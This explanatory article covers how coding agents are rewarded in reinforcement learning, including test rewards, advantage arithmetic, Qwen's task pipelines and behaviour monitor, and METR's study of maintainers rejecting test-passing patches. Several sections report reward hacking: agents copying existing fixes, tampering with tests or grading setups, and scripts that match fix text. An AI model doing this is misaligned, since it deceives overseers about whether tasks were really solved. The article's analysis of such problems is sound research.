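# Reward signals for coding agents and whether human judgement of code quality reaches training

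## How coding agents are rewarded, and what a reward can miss

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands to complete a task, such as fixing a reported bug. The companies that build these agents train them partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader (usually a program) gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. Often the reward depends only on whether the edited software passes a set of automated tests. This is a test reward.

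People who work on software want more than that from a change, because somebody has to read it, decide whether to accept it, and perhaps modify it two years later. Whether any of their judgement reaches the reward depends on how software projects handle changes and on some simple arithmetic in the training step.

### Patches, tests and review

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of changes to them. A patch is a set of edits to those files that a person or an agent proposes. Most projects also keep a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test for a function that adds sales tax might call it with a price of 100 and a rate of 20%, and fail unless the function returns 120.

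Most teams review a patch before merging it into the shared codebase. The author opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a parallel version of the code) into another. In code review, colleagues read the patch, comment on particular lines and ask for changes. A maintainer, who has authority to accept or reject patches in that project, decides whether to merge it. The pull request also shows test results, but in a separate tab from the reviewers' conversation, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*.

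Tests and reviewers do different jobs. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* leaves to software what software can check, and asks people to review the business logic, the tests themselves, and the readability and maintainability of the design. It also tells them to understand the code and read every changed line. *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs on Google's internal review tool, calls the readability and maintainability of the codebase the main goal of review, which makes catching bugs secondary.

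Many training tasks are built from pull requests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models does this. They take a merged pull request that resolved a reported issue and split it into a fix patch and a test patch. They then restore the repository to its state before the fix and give the agent the issue. They use the tests for grading only if they fail on the old code and pass with the human fix applied. A maintainer judged the original change, but the agent's score comes from the tests, and the reviewers' objections and reasons for accepting the fix play no part in it.

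### One training step

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses a simple reward in its coding stage. The system runs the task's tests on the final state of the files and returns 1.0 if all of them pass and 0.0 otherwise, with no model acting as judge.

A single reward of 1 or 0 gives little information about an attempt that may run to more than a hundred steps, so trainers compare attempts with one another. The agent tries the same task several times, and the attempts differ because the language model's output is partly random. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 16 attempts per task in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*. Training then updates the model so that attempts scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely.

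The usual measure of "above average" is the group-relative advantage, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, devised for mathematics problems. An earlier method needed a second model, about as large as the one in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. They used the average of the group instead:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

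Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. Take four attempts of which two pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1, −1. Other groups of four work the same way:

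| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

Every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, as in the software-repair training of *CUA-SWE* (2026). If an attempt contains both a sensible diagnosis and a pointless detour, training therefore makes both more likely or both less likely.

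Suppose one of the two passing patches fixes the cause of the bug in three clear lines, while the other works around the bug with special cases and duplicates a function the project already had. Both get +1. Dong and colleagues start from the observation that all passing attempts in a group have the same advantage, so training reinforces the clear patch and the unreadable one equally.

If all four attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and the advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which trainers set to zero.) The model then learns nothing from the reward on that task. It may still change slightly, because some recipes add a separate term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself (*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, 2026), but that term doesn't depend on which patch was better. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)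 discards groups with identical rewards and draws new tasks until every group in the batch has both successes and failures. It also reports that the number of tasks with a perfect score kept growing during training. This is a problem for code because once an agent passes a task every time, the quality of the passing patches is the main thing left to learn from that task, and a test reward gives no signal about it.

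Dong and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which turns +1 and −1 into +0.5 and −0.5. The company behind the Cursor code editor does the same. In *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor Research Team (2026) argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives small differences in behaviour enormous weight when every attempt in a group is equally correct. For example, if four passing patches each get 1 and one gets a bonus of 0.02 for tidy style, the full formula gives the tidy patch +1.73 and the others −0.58. Those are the same values that one success and three failures would get. With subtraction only, the tidy patch gets +0.015.

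Coding agents are commonly rewarded for passing tests, but some production systems already reward other qualities too. Cursor's reward also depends on how succinct the code is and how well it follows software engineering principles, with auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor adds more rewards when odd habits appear in training, such as when a model began leaving long trains of thought in code comments.

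Dong and colleagues instead have a model inspect all the attempts at a task and rank the passing ones on five criteria: whether the approach suits the problem, how precise the implementation is, how small the change is, whether it has side effects, and whether it fits the codebase. Their method reduces the advantage of low-ranked passes, then rescales the advantages of all the passes to restore their original total, so the higher-ranked passes gain what the others lose. In a group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, both passes start with an advantage of +0.5. If the cluttered patch's advantage is multiplied by 0.4 and the clean one's by 1, they end at about +0.29 and +0.71 after rescaling, while the failures stay at −0.5.

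After 28 training steps, the agent trained this way solved 62.2% of tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, against 50.2% for one trained on tests alone. Some of that gap comes from a decline in the tests-only agent, which had solved 58.5% eight steps earlier. The first agent's patches also scored higher on quality, 4.03 against 3.70 on a five-point scale. But a model, Claude Opus 5, gave those scores, and another model did the ranking during training, so no human reviewer applied the criteria, though a human reviewer would recognise them.

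### Four things a reward might track

"Good code" runs together several properties, and a reward can track one while missing the rest.

- The code works. It does what the task required and breaks nothing that worked before.
- It is well made. Code quality here means the properties of working code that make it easy to read, review and change, including its fit with the project's conventions.
- A maintainer would merge it. A patch is mergeable if it is good enough that a maintainer of that particular project would accept it.
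- A person understands it. Someone who has read the patch can say what it does, predict its behaviour and modify it correctly.

Working code can be badly made. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), lists programs that behave correctly but are hard to understand as one of the basic difficulties of reward design. A well-made patch may still be unmergeable, for example because the project does not want the feature. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has asked maintainers how often patches that pass tests fall short of merging.

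A maintainer can fail to understand a change even when it passes the tests and the code is good in every other way. Suppose a shop's invoice totals, added up over a year, come out slightly too high because the software always rounds half a cent upwards. An agent changes one line so that halves go to the nearest even cent, a standard accounting method that the programming language supports by name. The tests pass, and the line is clear and follows the project's conventions, so the maintainer merges it. A week later a colleague asks what an amount of 0.125 now becomes. The maintainer says 0.13, but the correct answer is 0.12. The maintainer also can't explain why the change corrected the totals.

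Nothing is wrong with that patch, and another maintainer might have known the rounding rule by heart. The first three properties depend only on the patch, or on the patch and the project's standards, while understanding also depends on who reads it. A grader that examines only the code will give the same score whether or not anyone could explain the code. It can reward clarity, which presumably makes understanding more likely, but finding out whether a reader understood the patch would require asking them.

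### Proxies and their errors

All of these rewards are measurable proxies for something that trainers want but cannot measure directly. One proxy is whether the code passes tests. Another is a score against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or model uses to grade a patch. A third is the output of a critic, also called a reward model, which is trained to predict how good an agent's attempt is. A fourth is code survival, the share of an agent's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged change.

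A proxy can accept a bad patch (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative), and both errors occur with tests. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites earlier work that found incorrect patches passing the tests of SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of real software issues. It also cites work on tests so restrictive that they can fail valid solutions. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the task never mentioned.

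Such mistakes distort training as well as scores. In the earlier group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, if one of the passing patches is wrong, the update still pushes the model towards it with a weight of +1. If one of the failing patches is correct, the update pushes the model away from it with a weight of −1.

What counts as an error also depends on which of the four properties the reward is meant to track. A "pass" for the cluttered patch that works is correct if the aim is working code, but may be a false positive if the aim is mergeable code. A test suite with no errors as a measure of working code could therefore have many as a measure of mergeable code.

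Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When the reward comes from tests, the Qwen team treat it as a special kind of false positive. Ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests, whereas in reward hacking the agent exploits an opening, for instance by finding the original fix on the internet and copying it. The team consider this an inevitable result of optimizing an imperfect objective for long enough, because a model learning to satisfy a proxy also learns where the proxy differs from what was intended.

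### Three demands on a signal

The Qwen team judges reward signals by three standards. Scalability is whether trainers can produce the signal cheaply in the quantity training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the signal stays reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and while an increasingly capable model optimizes against it.

They claim that most existing approaches meet only two of these criteria. Tests are scalable and relatively robust but cover only a small part of the intent. Language models acting as judges are scalable and faithful, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Expert human review is faithful and robust but does not scale.

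This is a useful map of the problem, but it is an argument rather than a measurement, and each entry is a matter of degree. The word "relatively" is an important qualification for tests, since the team's own training runs produced agents that passed without properly solving the task. Model judges can be slow. Dong and colleagues first used Claude Opus 5 as their grader, but it took around 2,000 seconds per group of attempts. This delayed training enough that they switched to their own grader, which took around 600 seconds.

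The case against human review at full scale is the strongest of the three. If the batch of 128 in Dong and colleagues' coding run counts tasks, then 16 attempts at each makes 2,048 patches per update. At ten minutes a patch, which is a guess and probably too low for long tasks, reviewing one update would take about 340 hours. The run lasted at least 52 updates, so one reviewer would need about nine working years to cover it.

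Calling human review faithful also assumes that the reviewer reads and understands every line, as Microsoft asks. The maintainer in the invoice example was an expert but approved the change without understanding it, and a reward based on that approval would have counted the change as a success. A signal could meet all three standards, being easy to produce, hard to game and faithful to the user's request, and still be the same whether or not anyone could explain the code. The user's intent could arguably include understanding, since a team that has to maintain its software presumably wants to understand it, and the Qwen team acknowledge that people often can't state what they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. But the reward would then have to measure understanding, and neither a test result nor a maintainer's approval does.

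## Test suites as the reward: Qwen's training runs

Tens of millions of pull requests from open-source projects are public, and many contain both a fix and tests for it. Trainers can turn these into practice tasks without human review, which is a large part of why tests became the usual reward for coding agents.

### From a merged pull request to a training task

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Qwen team's automated pipeline for splitting a merged pull request into a fix and its tests. A language model splits the pull request, then acts as a building agent inside a container, a packaged copy of the project with all the other software it needs. The agent writes a short script that reports pass or fail, and can apply or remove the human fix to check that the script distinguishes fixed code from unfixed code. If the script fails this check, the agent tries again.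 On a held-out set, these retries raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

The building agent can cheat too, by writing a script that searches the source files for the text of the human fix without running any code. Such a script would tell the two states apart, but it would also reject every correct fix that was written differently. A language model therefore inspects each script and throws out those that only match text. When Chen and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.5 as the builder on 320 pull requests, 85.0% of its scripts told the two states apart, but only 77.8% also passed this inspection.

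If a pull request's own tests are awkward to run, the building agent may write new ones, so a person may not have written the tests behind the reward. The merged fix always comes from people and serves as the example that the script must accept.

The method scales because no step needs a person. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) processed 6 million pull requests into about 100,000 tasks. Chen and colleagues started with 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks, or about one for every 41 pull requests. Their filters removed very large changes as well as untested ones, so the agent trains mostly on modest, well-tested changes. Once a task exists, grading another attempt takes only the computing time to run the script.

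### Rewarding resemblance to the human fix

Before so many runnable tasks existed, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Meta, tried a reward computed without running any code. In *SWE-RL*, they gave badly formatted answers −1 and scored all others between 0 and 1 by how closely their text resembled the patch the project had merged. They measured the resemblance with a standard Python function that counts the characters matching in order, doubles the count and divides by the combined length of the two texts.

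If the human fix contains the line `if count > 0:`, an agent that writes `if count < 0:` scores 0.92 on that line alone, even though it has reversed the condition. An agent that writes `if 0 < count:`, which is equivalent to the human line, scores 0.69.

Even so, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained with this reward solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues that people had checked. For each issue, it generated 500 candidate patches and used tests to help choose one. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their reward might discourage solutions that work equally well but look different, and they planned to add feedback from running the code. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) adds this feedback by having one model plant bugs in a codebase and then try to repair them, with a reward for repairs based on test results.

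Test rewards can accept a correct fix however it is written, but they drop the similarity score's partial credit for choosing the same names, layout and location as the merged patch's author. Wei and colleagues measured how many issues their model solved, so it is unknown whether its patches also became easier to review.

### Do the tests match the task?

A script that fails before the fix and passes after it may still test the wrong thing. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team's report of June 2026, gives examples from real projects. One task's entire instruction was "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for two unrelated operators. Another referred the reader to a private chat channel. A third asked for a fix to an import error, but its tests checked plasma physics calculations. The tests for a fourth required a misspelled message.

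To find such tasks, the team built a judge, a language-model agent that explores the container, runs commands and reads the tests. It checks whether the instruction is clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt and whether the tests match the instruction.

The team compared the judge's answers with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the human labelers agreed with, and recall is the share of the labelers' positive verdicts that the judge also gave. When given worked examples and the human fix, the judge had 100% precision and 83.1% recall on clarity, and 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall on whether the tests matched. If a positive verdict means "matches", as the label's name implies, people considered the tests mismatched in about a quarter of the tasks that the judge approved on this question.

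Filtering tasks with this imperfect judge still improved the trained agent's scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were about the same. The team also found that bad tasks were much more common among those no attempt had solved, so a trainer who collects unsolved tasks because they look difficult will collect many broken ones.

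But the judge compares the tests with the written instruction, and the team recognises that the real aim of a change may depend on offline discussions, project conventions or maintainers' expectations. If neither the instruction nor the tests mention a convention, there is no mismatch for the judge to flag.

### Watching how the agent passed

Even well-matched tests grade only the final state of the files. An agent can reach that state by finding and copying the existing fix, interfering with the tests or the grading setup, or tailoring its code to the tests it can see. The Qwen team removed later changes from the project histories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it, but agents still found finished solutions in 4.3% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72.3% passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. Attempts that interfered with the tests or the grading setup passed less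 often than average, which the team credits to its precautions. Agents may also have turned to interference when a task was going badly, and the correlation cannot separate the two explanations.

The team responded with a behaviour monitor. It checks the log of each attempt, including the commands, the network requests and the files opened or edited, against a list of suspicious patterns. When it finds one, training penalises that part of the attempt. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model reads a sample of new attempts, favouring those that passed the tests or set off the monitor, and adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

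The table compares agents trained with and without the monitor. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the pass rate based on the tests alone.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes by shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
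| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

Anyone looking only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse on all three benchmarks.

"Clean" here means only that the monitor did not fire, so a pass obtained by a shortcut missing from its list counts as clean. The monitor also supplied the penalties during training, so the agent could have learned to avoid the listed patterns while finding some other way to the answer. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic graders for robots, proposes checking for this problem by scoring the trained system once with the grader used in training and again with a panel of graders not used in training. Real improvement should show up in both scores. Qwen's table has only scores from the grader used in training.

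The clean rate without the monitor is also hard to interpret, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure, even though some of the flagged agents could have written the fix they looked up. The 20-point rise therefore combines better problem-solving with less use of shortcuts, in unknown proportions. Undetected cheating is still unlikely to explain most of the rise, since the overall pass rate fell when the shortcuts disappeared.

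Other developers have had the same problem. According to the report on Xiaomi's model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the team searched its training tasks for exploits and found many that it had not observed during training and that its existing clean-up did not cover. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that checks every passing patch for signs of cheating and sets the reward to zero if it finds any.

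### Does every fixed reward wear out?

The Qwen team concludes from this work that no fixed reward function stays effective as the agent improves, so the way its work is checked must develop too. The agent may learn to exploit errors in a fixed reward, or may satisfy it so reliably that it no longer separates good attempts from bad.

The second failure occurs because training works by comparing attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task that every attempt passes. But a trainer can add harder tasks and keep the same rule, a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. Whether that counts as a new reward is partly a matter of definition. The claim about exploitation is the one that needs evidence.

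Qwen's training curves show that, without the monitor, the test pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. The clean rate fell sharply late in that run, but held up when the monitor was used. A fixed test reward therefore stopped being a good measure of honest repair in the unmonitored run.

The curves cannot show that the monitor had to keep changing, because the team compared a regularly updated monitor only with having no monitor. They didn't test a monitor whose list stayed fixed from the start. If that had worked equally well, adding a monitor would have been enough, without updating it. The curves also depend on the monitor's own classification of what was clean. They follow only one model, so they are weak evidence of what happens across models of very different ability.

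*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. This rules out a perfect universal checker, but it applies equally to a checker updated weekly and does not imply that a fixed checker gets worse during training.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause in a small experiment. Models learned to explain the decisions of rule-checking programs, a task for which an exact grader exists. The researchers trained models on deliberately flawed graders while the exact one scored every attempt in the background. Training on one over-generous grader led to a lower true score than training on the exact grader in every repeat of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats. Neither grader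 changed during training, so the harm came from the over-generous grader's errors. The models were small and the task was narrow, and nobody has an exact grader for software repair.

The evidence indicates that a fixed reward can become less trustworthy during training if it errs in the agent's favour, so trainers need to keep checking it. Qwen's broader claim, that every fixed reward must eventually fail, is still a prediction.

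### Tests that reject good patches

Overly strict tests make an agent look worse than it is, whereas shortcuts inflate its score. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1%).

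Some tests required implementation details the task never specified, and some prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests checked. Other tests covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass, and a few prompts suggested the wrong behaviour. OpenAI says some tests were too strict because developers write tests for a pull request to confirm one particular change, and have no reason to make them accept every other valid solution. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

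The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 482 of the 731 tasks sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was weak tests, which make a task easier to pass. The other passes on broken tasks, at least 36, were on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. Models may be good at guessing unstated requirements, or they may know the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

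An earlier audit found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had material faults, and 35.5% had tests so strict that they rejected working solutions. Those rates do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems for their difficulty, but they are consistent with Qwen's finding that broken tasks are more common among the unsolved ones.

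These audits examined benchmarks, but the Qwen pipeline draws its training tasks from the same kind of source. An agent trained on overly strict tests learns to guess what the original author wrote. Qwen's monitor experiment used both benchmarks, so the faults also affect its absolute scores. They affect the comparison between the two agents less, because both faced the same tasks.

### Why the share of tests passed misleads

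A reward of 1 or 0 scores a nearly finished patch the same as a useless one. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives partial credit, but *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on this reward collapsed early. The paper attributes the collapse to three imbalances. Many tests may check one function while a single test checks another. Most tests in a suite protect behaviour that already works, and only a few check the requested change. Easy tests also count as much as hard ones.

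Suppose a suite has 18 tests that already pass and two new ones for the requested feature. Patch A does nothing. Patch B passes one new test but breaks two old ones. Patch C passes the same new test and breaks nothing.

| Patch | Old tests passed | New tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Share passed | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| B | 16 of 18 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
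| C | 18 of 18 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.4 |

Rewarding an agent for the share of tests passed gives it good reason to leave the code alone. Doing nothing earns 0.90, which is more than a flawed attempt at the feature earns. In Xu and colleagues' training data, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3% of the positive advantages went to patches that left the share of tests passed unchanged.

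CodeLift puts tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches into one group, and likewise groups patches with identical results. Each test group $g$ then gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

where $d_g$ is the fraction of patch groups that fail it. In the example, 16 old tests pass on every patch and get no weight. The two old tests that only B breaks form one group with $d = 1/3$. The new test that only A fails also has $d = 1/3$, and the new test that nobody passes has $d = 1$. Dividing by the total of 5/3 gives weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Doing nothing no longer beats B, and C comes out clearly ahead.

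CodeLift also scores the code whenever the agent pauses to run its own tests, so useful early steps can earn credit even if a later edit spoils them. An agent trained with both parts solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, compared with 34.6% for one trained on the all-or-nothing reward. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, it solved 20.2%, compared with 16.5%. The experiments covered only Python, and all the training runs used the same random seed, so it is uncertain how much the gains would vary between runs.

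Xu and colleagues use patch quality to mean progress towards passing the hidden tests. Their method extracts more information from those tests but adds no human judgement. Once every attempt passes every test, all the weights are zero and the reward again cannot distinguish better patches from worse ones.

### Patches that no test can separate

Even if all these repairs succeeded, so that the tests matched the task, accepted every valid solution and rewarded no shortcuts, the solutions that pass would still vary in quality. The Qwen team points out in its conclusion that they would range from fixes for the underlying cause to workarounds that hide the symptom.

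A customer page might crash because an import step sometimes loses the postal address. One patch corrects the import. Another makes the page show a blank line where the address should be. Both patches pass a test that only opens the page. Because they behave differently, a better test could distinguish them by importing a customer and checking that the address is still there.

Adding tests cannot distinguish between patches that behave the same way. One patch might correct the import by calling the project's existing address function, while another copies that function's 40 lines into a new file. If both give the same result for every input, they get the same score on every test of behaviour, even though a maintainer could easily merge the first and send the second back.

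## Maintainers review patches that pass the tests: METR's study

METR has twice had people review agents' patches to see how many of those that pass the tests are also fit to merge.

### A small first attempt

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original authors' tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

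Only four of those 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that a passing patch needed 26 more minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original authors typically took for a whole task.

One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting characters such as emoji. METR considered the agent's code functionally identical to the human version, but it was longer, included redundant type checks and did not use the project's existing counting function. METR estimated that fixing the code would take 15 minutes.

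Four passing patches from one model are very little evidence, and the reviewers did not maintain either project. They also knew that an AI had written the code.

### Four maintainers, 95 issues

For the larger study, published in March, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches they reviewed came from five models that the research organisation Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark.

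METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. A maintainer then accepted it or requested changes, as in ordinary review. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, a random half of the fixes the projects had merged for these issues. They knew people had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which.

Hiding the author matters because reviewers treat AI patches differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's change than a person's, and 21 were more willing. METR acknowledges that its maintainers may still have recognised a fix their project had merged, or guessed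 from the style that an AI wrote a patch. Either could exaggerate the gap between agents and people.

Two other choices favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. All four passing patches in the 2025 study had missing tests.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests (METR's groups of passing patches contain 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63). They reviewed the other 31, which had failed, in a pilot and a secondary check. AttractivePenguin's blog post *SWE-bench Scores Are Lying to You* wrongly describes all 296 as passing. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* gives 296 only as the number reviewed.

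METR analysed 329 reviews of passing patches to check whether maintainers became harsher after seeing several patches for the same issue, and found no such effect. The figure of 329 is hard to explain, because the 265 AI patches and 47 human ones add up to only 312.

### From 34.9 points to 24.2

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers accepted their patches. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

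Some of this gap comes from the strictness or inconsistency of the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human patches even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

$$\text{normalised merge rate} = \frac{\text{raw merge rate}}{0.68}$$

A model with a raw rate of 34% gets a normalised rate of 50%, which means maintainers accepted its work half as often as they accepted merged human work. The adjustment doesn't change the test scores, because every human patch passes the tests. It reduces the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

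The two gaps together imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after normalisation. So maintainers rejected about 61% of the passing patches, or about 42% after normalisation. METR's summary that maintainers would not merge "roughly half" lies between these figures. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gives a range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the results before normalisation.

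METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. If the maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches, a standard 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. The average gap would be about 15 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%. It would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%, so the gap's existence is much more certain than its size.

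Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they wrongly accepted 10% of unmergeable patches, the 39% acceptance rate among passing patches would mean that about half were mergeable, whereas METR's method gives 57%. METR had no set of patches known to be unmergeable, so it could not measure this error.

METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected the patches that failed the tests. The 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues. That supports the assumption, but the sample is small and not random. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found overly strict tests, so METR may have missed some good patches.

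### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to fix the issue properly, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards.

The reasons for failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. The acceptance rate hardly improved with Claude Opus 4. Fewer attempts failed the tests, but more had poor quality as their main fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

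METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
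| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual time horizon estimates are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. METR trusts only the broad finding that horizons are much longer when based on test results than on maintainers' reviews.

For someone training a coding agent, the reasons for rejections matter as much as their number. If a patch passes the tests but doesn't fix the issue, the tests missed a functional fault that better tests might catch. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul suggested to LeadDev that some rejections reflect insufficient tests. He also thought that many of the quality complaints were a matter of the maintainer's opinion.

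Some review requirements can also be written as tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) took constraints from maintainers' reviews, such as keeping a change compatible with existing uses, and wrote separate tests for them. Many repairs that passed the functional tests still violated these constraints. A trainer could reward patches for passing such tests without asking a maintainer about each one, but only for requirements that someone has already identified and that can be checked by running code.

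### Is the gap growing?

Normalised merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the estimate has the opposite sign.

The raw gap could grow without passing patches getting worse. If maintainers accepted 40% of passing patches from every model, a model that passed 32% of tasks would have a gap of 19 points, and one that passed 66% would have a gap of 40. These are close to the pass rates of the oldest and newest models in the study.

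Entropic Thoughts' re-analysis, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, used only the merge rates. The author repeatedly left out one model, fitted a pattern to the others and measured how well it predicted the missing one. A constant rate had a squared error of 0.0100, against 0.0117 for a single step up and 0.0129 for a steady rise. The author concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

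Five models are too few to support that conclusion. The author sees a possible step up in late 2024, but the constant rate outperformed the step too, so this method may miss real changes of that size. An acceptance rate also misses some progress, because maintainers still reject a model's patches when they improve from wrong to merely untidy.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results do not show how often maintainers would accept patches from current agents. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects progress to close even large gaps quickly, according to The Decoder.

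### One attempt and no revisions

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study used only one benchmark and one agent setup, and METR warns that maintainers' standards may change as agents write more code.

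The lack of revision seriously limits what the study shows about how useful an agent is at work. It matters less for judging a test reward, which also scores a single attempt and would have reinforced the passing patches that maintainers rejected.

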